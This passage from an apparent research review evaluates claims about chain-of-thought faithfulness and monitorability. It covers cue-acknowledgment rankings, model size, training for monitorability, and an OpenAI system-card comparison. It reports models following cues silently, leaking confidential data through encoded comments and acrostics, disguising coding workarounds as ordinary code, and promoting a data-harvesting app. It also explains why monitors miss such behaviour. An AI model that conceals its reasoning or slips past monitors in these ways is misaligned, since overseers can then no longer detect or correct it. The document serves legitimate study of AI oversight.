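| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,193 | 74.8% | 94.8% | 66.6% | 12.1 / 2.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 554 | 73.1% | 91.2% | 64.2% | 6.0 / 2.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1,308 | 68.3% | 98.9% | 69.5% | 16.7 / 0.6 |
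| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 900 | 62.8% | 75.1% | 59.2% | 13.4 / 9.0 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 732 | 60.9% | 67.4% | 61.0% | 11.5 / 9.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 580 | 56.9% | 80.2% | 53.6% | 10.0 / 4.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 982 | 56.3% | 66.5% | 53.9% | 17.2 / 13.2 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 612 | 39.7% | 37.1% | 39.8% | 14.8 / 15.5 |

Young's companion paper contradicts the claim that the ranking is stable. In it, Young reports a rank correlation of 0.67 between the two classifiers, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.90. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first under the pipeline and seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third. Of the 66 pairs of models, 15 change order.

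Eleven of those 15 pairs involve Qwen3.5-27B or OLMo-3.1-32B. Among the other ten models, only 4 of 45 pairs change order, so the claim of stability is roughly right for most of the list. But someone choosing a model from one classifier's ranking couldn't have known which two models would move.

### Mentioning a cue and relying on it

The classifiers disagree mainly about what counts as an acknowledgment. In one of Young's examples, a model notes that the professor suggested B, then analyses the chemistry and writes that it also arrives at B. The pipeline counts this as an acknowledgment because the phrase matches, but Sonnet doesn't because the model presents its conclusion as independent. Of 2,034 flips on professor cues, 883 were counted as acknowledged only by the pipeline and 2 only by Sonnet.

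Young regards both readings as defensible. A mention is enough for someone reading transcripts for hidden influences, because it tells them where to look. Testing whether the model explains its answer truthfully requires the stricter standard. When the model switches to the professor's answer, its claim to have reached that answer independently is probably false, but the pipeline still counts it as an acknowledgment. Qwen3.5-27B's 98.9% is therefore closer to a rate of mentioning the cue than to an acknowledgment rate.

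Sonnet's verdicts also have problems. For cues hidden in a question's metadata, Sonnet accepted 297 flips that the pipeline rejected. In Young's example of such a case, the model writes only that an answer fits "the expected format", which is weak evidence that it is disclosing a planted answer key. Nobody labelled a sample by hand, so neither classifier's error rate is known.

The errors may also differ between models. Sonnet received at most 8,000 characters (roughly 2,000 tokens of English) of each chain, taken from the beginning and the end. The median chain is under 1,000 tokens for GPT-OSS-120B, MiniMax-M2.5 and Seed-1.6-Flash, but 2,888 for Qwen3.5-27B and 3,818 for OLMo-3-7B. Sonnet therefore received typical chains from the first three models in full but not the middle of typical chains from the other two, so it would have missed any acknowledgments there.

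### What remains of the ranking

The mix of cues also affects how the models rank. When each type of cue gets equal weight, the spread between the top and bottom models shrinks from 50 points to 35. GPT-OSS-120B goes from 16.6 points ahead of Qwen3.5-27B to 4.4 points behind it, a 21-point change that comes entirely from the weighting. A single average also hides large differences between cues. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 96.4% of its flips when the cue described an automated grader and 24.2% when it quoted a professor.

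Counting silent flips changes the comparison again. Seed-1.6-Flash has by far the lowest acknowledgment rate, but with Sonnet as the classifier it has fewer silent flips than Qwen3.5-27B and QwQ-32B because it follows cues less often. Qwen3.5-27B has the fewest silent flips of all twelve models under the pipeline but the second most under Sonnet, so a developer deciding whether it is safe to use with untrusted text would reach opposite conclusions depending on the classifier.

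The comparison between the two ends of the list survives. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale beats Seed-1.6-Flash under both classifiers, on all five types of cue and on silent flips. Their rates differ by about 50 points or more on three cue types. On cues about the model's own earlier answer, the gap is only 4.5 points and a typical model has about 54 flips, so the order on those cues is uncertain. The order of most models between these two is undetermined.

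Young also infers that newer models in a family are more faithful than older ones. The evidence for DeepSeek is fairly good, since V3.2-Speciale has a higher acknowledgment rate than R1 on every type of cue, although weighting the cue types equally cuts its lead from 15 points to 8. For Qwen, the conclusion depends on the estimand. Qwen3.5-27B has a higher overall rate than the older QwQ-32B, but under Sonnet it has almost as many silent flips, and its rate on professor cues is 41 points lower. The general claim is undetermined because there are only two families and no scores on shared flips.

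Settling these questions would take little new computation. Young has released the model outputs and the verdict on each flip, so anyone could rescore any two models on the question-cue pairs that flipped both models' answers.

### Model size

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues compared models from one family, ranging from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. They measured how often a model's answer changed when it wrote a chain of thought first, and treated more frequent changes as a sign of greater faithfulness. Scores peaked at 13 billion parameters and fell beyond that size, which suggested that larger models reason less faithfully.

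Bentham and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2024 with three other model families and, under some conditions, found a similar rise and fall. However, a weak model that always picks option A will give the same answer with and without a chain of thought, so it is scored as ignoring its reasoning. Bentham and colleagues corrected for this bias using how often each model chose the same letter after the options were shuffled. The apparent unfaithfulness of the smaller models then dropped considerably, which weakens the evidence that faithfulness at first rises with size.

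The fall among larger models has a different explanation. Even after the correction, the measure closely tracked accuracy (R² = 0.74, a correlation of about 0.86). Part of this link is arithmetic. If a model is right on 90% of questions without a chain of thought and 95% with one, it must be right both times on at least 85% of them, so its answer can change on at most 15%, however faithfully it reasons. If a model is right on 40% without a chain and 60% with one, its answer could change on every question.

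Lanham and colleagues' comparison had no selection problem, since every model answered the same questions and every answer counted. It can't show which models were more faithful, because the measure doesn't distinguish a model that ignores its reasoning from one that doesn't need it. It does support the narrower claim that, on a fixed set of questions, the largest models in the family they studied depended less on written reasoning than the 13-billion-parameter model did. That matters for oversight because a model that can do a task without writing anything down gives a monitor less to read.

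The effect of model size on how often models acknowledge cues is undetermined. Young found almost no linear relationship between acknowledgment and the number of active parameters (R² = 0.07). But with twelve models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. The two OLMo models come closest to a controlled comparison. The 32-billion-parameter version leads the 7-billion-parameter one by 24 points under Sonnet but trails it by 8 under the pipeline.

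### Training models to be easier to monitor

Fu and colleagues trained three models, Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Mistral Small 3.2-24B, to describe how cues and other added information affected their answers. They tried three methods:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned from chains of thought written by a copy of itself that had private instructions to explain the cue's role.
- In reinforcement learning, the model earned 4 points for giving the target answer and attributing it to the cue, lost 2 points if it did only one of these, and got nothing if it did neither.
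- In on-policy self-distillation, the model wrote its own chains, and training moved each token towards what the instructed copy would have written.

Three monitors then read chains of thought from each of the nine trained models on twelve tasks, which gives 27 comparisons with the untrained versions. Each comparison uses two scores, which multiply either the upper or the lower bound on causal recall by the share of cued runs without the target answer that the monitor correctly does not flag. The upper-bound score rose in all 27 comparisons. The lower-bound score rose in 26 and fell by 0.21 points in the other. The 27 results are not independent, because the three monitors read the same chains from the same nine models.

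Fu and colleagues use a better design than most. They score the trained and untrained versions only on items where the cue has a positive estimated effect on both, so different eligible sets can't explain the gains. But they estimate each effect from only eight runs per arm. An item with p0 = p1 = 0.3, where the cue has no effect, would pass for one version about 39% of the time and for both about 15% of the time.

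Even with perfect estimates, two rising bounds wouldn't show that causal recall rose. Suppose that training moves the range from 40–80% to 50–90%. Causal recall could have been 75% before and 55% after. A rise is certain only when the new lower bound is above the old upper bound, so that the ranges don't overlap. The published scores include both situations:

| Model, method and monitor | Before training, lower to upper | After training, lower to upper | Ranges overlap |
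|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, reinforcement learning, GPT-OSS-120B | 36.6 to 45.8 | 61.6 to 76.3 | No |
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuning, Llama3.3-70B | 56.0 to 60.4 | 64.4 to 69.0 | No |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reinforcement learning, GPT-OSS-120B | 68.3 to 73.5 | 68.4 to 74.3 | Yes |
| Mistral, self-distillation, Llama3.3-70B | 39.9 to 48.1 | 39.7 to 50.9 | Yes |

The ranges don't overlap in 14 of the 27 comparisons. This is stronger evidence than the count of rising scores, but the tables give one untrained score for all three methods, so the count of 14 assumes that this score applies to each method's shared items. The ranges also describe causal recall multiplied by the monitor's accuracy on the other runs, and training may have improved only that accuracy. Reinforcement learning directly penalised chains that claimed to follow a cue when the answer didn't.

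The estimated ranges are also probably too narrow, because selecting items with a positive estimated effect inflates R, which lowers the upper bound and raises the lower one. Only 3 of the 14 separations exceed 5 points, and all 3 occur after reinforcement learning. Mistral's gain under GPT-OSS-120B is the most convincing, with almost 16 points between the two ranges.

On one task, where the cue suggests an answer to a logic problem, Qwen3.5-4B's upper-bound score rose by 12.45 points after self-distillation, while its lower-bound score fell by 6.22. This can happen even if the model acknowledges the cue as often as before, because a rise in p0 alone pushes the two bounds apart. The wider range means only that the data constrain causal recall less than before. Someone who saw only the upper-bound score, the kind OpenAI reports, would conclude that the model had become much more open on this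 task.

Training may also have changed how the models behave. The reward gave 4 points for following a cue openly and none for ignoring it, so a model could score higher by following cues more often. Fu and colleagues illustrate their results with a prompt about marketing a VPN app that secretly collects user data. The untrained Qwen3.5-9B writes that it must refuse to deceive users, but then promotes the app's privacy. The trained versions also promote privacy, but write that they do so because the prompt tells them to put downloads first. All three monitors flagged the trained chains every time and the untrained chain almost never.

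A monitor has more information after training, but the app's users are no better off. The attribution might also be false, because the prompt without the added pressure already describes the app as marketed on privacy, and the model might have promoted privacy anyway.

The claim that training raised measured monitorability on these tasks survives. Fu and colleagues say that higher scores don't establish higher causal recall, and whether causal recall rose is undetermined for most of the comparisons.

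### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI compared only these two models under ordinary conditions, where nobody prompts the model to evade a monitor, so the comparison can't support a claim about earlier OpenAI models in general.

The tests come from *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), which argues that accuracy and similar metrics can't reliably compare models. It instead multiplies the monitor's true positive rate by its true negative rate. Neither rate depends directly on how common a behaviour is, so a model that misbehaves more often doesn't automatically get a different score. The rates can still depend on which cases each model produces.

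In the tests that use cues, sensitivity is the upper bound on causal recall. OpenAI selects items for these tests with the split-sample rule that Guan and colleagues introduced after noise had produced a false drop in the sandbagging score, so the same mistake is unlikely to recur. In other tests, a grader labels the behaviour directly, for example whether the model cheated on a coding task. These tests don't require working out what a cue caused, but each model still has its own set of positive cases.

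OpenAI charts an individual test only if both models had reportable results on it at most levels of reasoning effort. This makes the sets of tests comparable, but OpenAI doesn't report whether the same items within each test were eligible for both models.

At medium reasoning effort, Astra scored lower than Sol on almost every test when the monitor read only the chain of thought. Most of the difference arose because Astra wrote much shorter chains, some of them empty. OpenAI therefore also compared the models at similar chain lengths, and the results varied by test:

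| Test | Astra compared with Sol at longer, similar chain lengths |
|---|---|
| Health questions with missing evidence | Gap largely closes |
| Concealed side tasks (ShadeArena) | Gap largely closes |
| Impossible coding tasks | Gap closes at longer lengths but remains at short ones |
| Health questions with a patient's opinion | Astra remains lower |
| Destructive actions | Astra remains lower |

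Matching on length changes the estimand. Chain length is part of a model's behaviour, and someone who deploys Astra at medium effort gets the short chains, so the comparison at equal effort is the relevant one for them. The length-matched comparison measures whether Astra reveals less than Sol in the same amount of text. On most of these tests it does not, once the chains are long enough. The length-matched comparison also pairs different effort levels, because Astra needs a higher setting to write as much as Sol.

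The test with a patient's opinion most resembles a cue test. The opinion shifts Astra's answers, but the reasons in its chains look independent of the opinion. Astra's final answers cite the opinion more often than Sol's do, so some of the disclosure has moved from the reasoning to the answer, which lowers any score based on the chain alone. Across all the tests, a monitor that read everything still generally did worse on Astra.

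Some differences between the scores have little to do with openness. On one concealed side task, both models leaked the same confidential figures. Astra scored higher with a monitor that saw only actions because it hid the figures in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics. On a test of whether the model asks for confirmation before acting, part of Astra's lead came from two cases that the monitor missed in Sol's runs.

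The monitor was GPT-5.6 Sol, which may interpret its own style of reasoning more easily. On the coding tasks, Sol openly described its workaround as bypassing a constraint, while Astra described its own as ordinary modular code, and the monitor missed more of Astra's workarounds. A different monitor might miss fewer. The choice of monitor is therefore a confound when the aim is to learn which model is more candid, but it is part of the result when the aim is to learn how well OpenAI's current monitors work.

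The claim holds for a narrower estimand, which is how much of a model's behavior a Sol monitor detects when it reads only the chain of thought. At the same reasoning effort, the monitor detects less of Astra's behavior than of Sol's. The evidence doesn't settle whether Astra is less likely than Sol to disclose a cue that sways both models. The gap persists for patients' opinions, which suggests that Astra might be less likely to disclose at least that kind of cue.

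### Verdicts

| Claim | Verdict | Data that would settle what is open |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 acknowledges cues more often than DeepSeek-V3 | Survives for a narrower estimand: explicit statements that a professor's opinion influenced the answer | Both models' rates on questions that flip both, for several types of cue, with mentions counted separately |
| Reasoning models take fewer unacknowledged shortcuts in mathematics | Undetermined | Shortcut rates on problems that both models in each pair solved |
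| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale discloses more than Seed-1.6-Flash | Survives | Shared flips would show the size of the gap |
| The ranking of twelve open-weight models is stable across classifiers | Fails | For the true order: human labels for a sample from every model, and scores on shared flips |
| Newer models in a family disclose more than older ones | Undetermined | Shared flips within more than two families |
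| Larger models reason less faithfully | Fails; the narrower claim that the largest models tested depended less on written reasoning survives | For disclosure: cue tests on several sizes from one family, with repeated runs and full chains for the judge |
| Training raises measured monitorability | Survives for the tasks and monitors tested | None needed for this claim |
| Training raises causal recall | Undetermined for most comparisons | Items with p0 near zero, more runs per arm, and recall reported separately from false alarms |
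| GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol | Survives for a narrower estimand: chain-of-thought monitoring by Sol at equal reasoning effort | Scores from a monitor unrelated to either model |
| GPT-6 Astra is less candid than GPT-5.6 Sol when a cue sways it | Undetermined | p0, p1 and a for both models on the items that move both |
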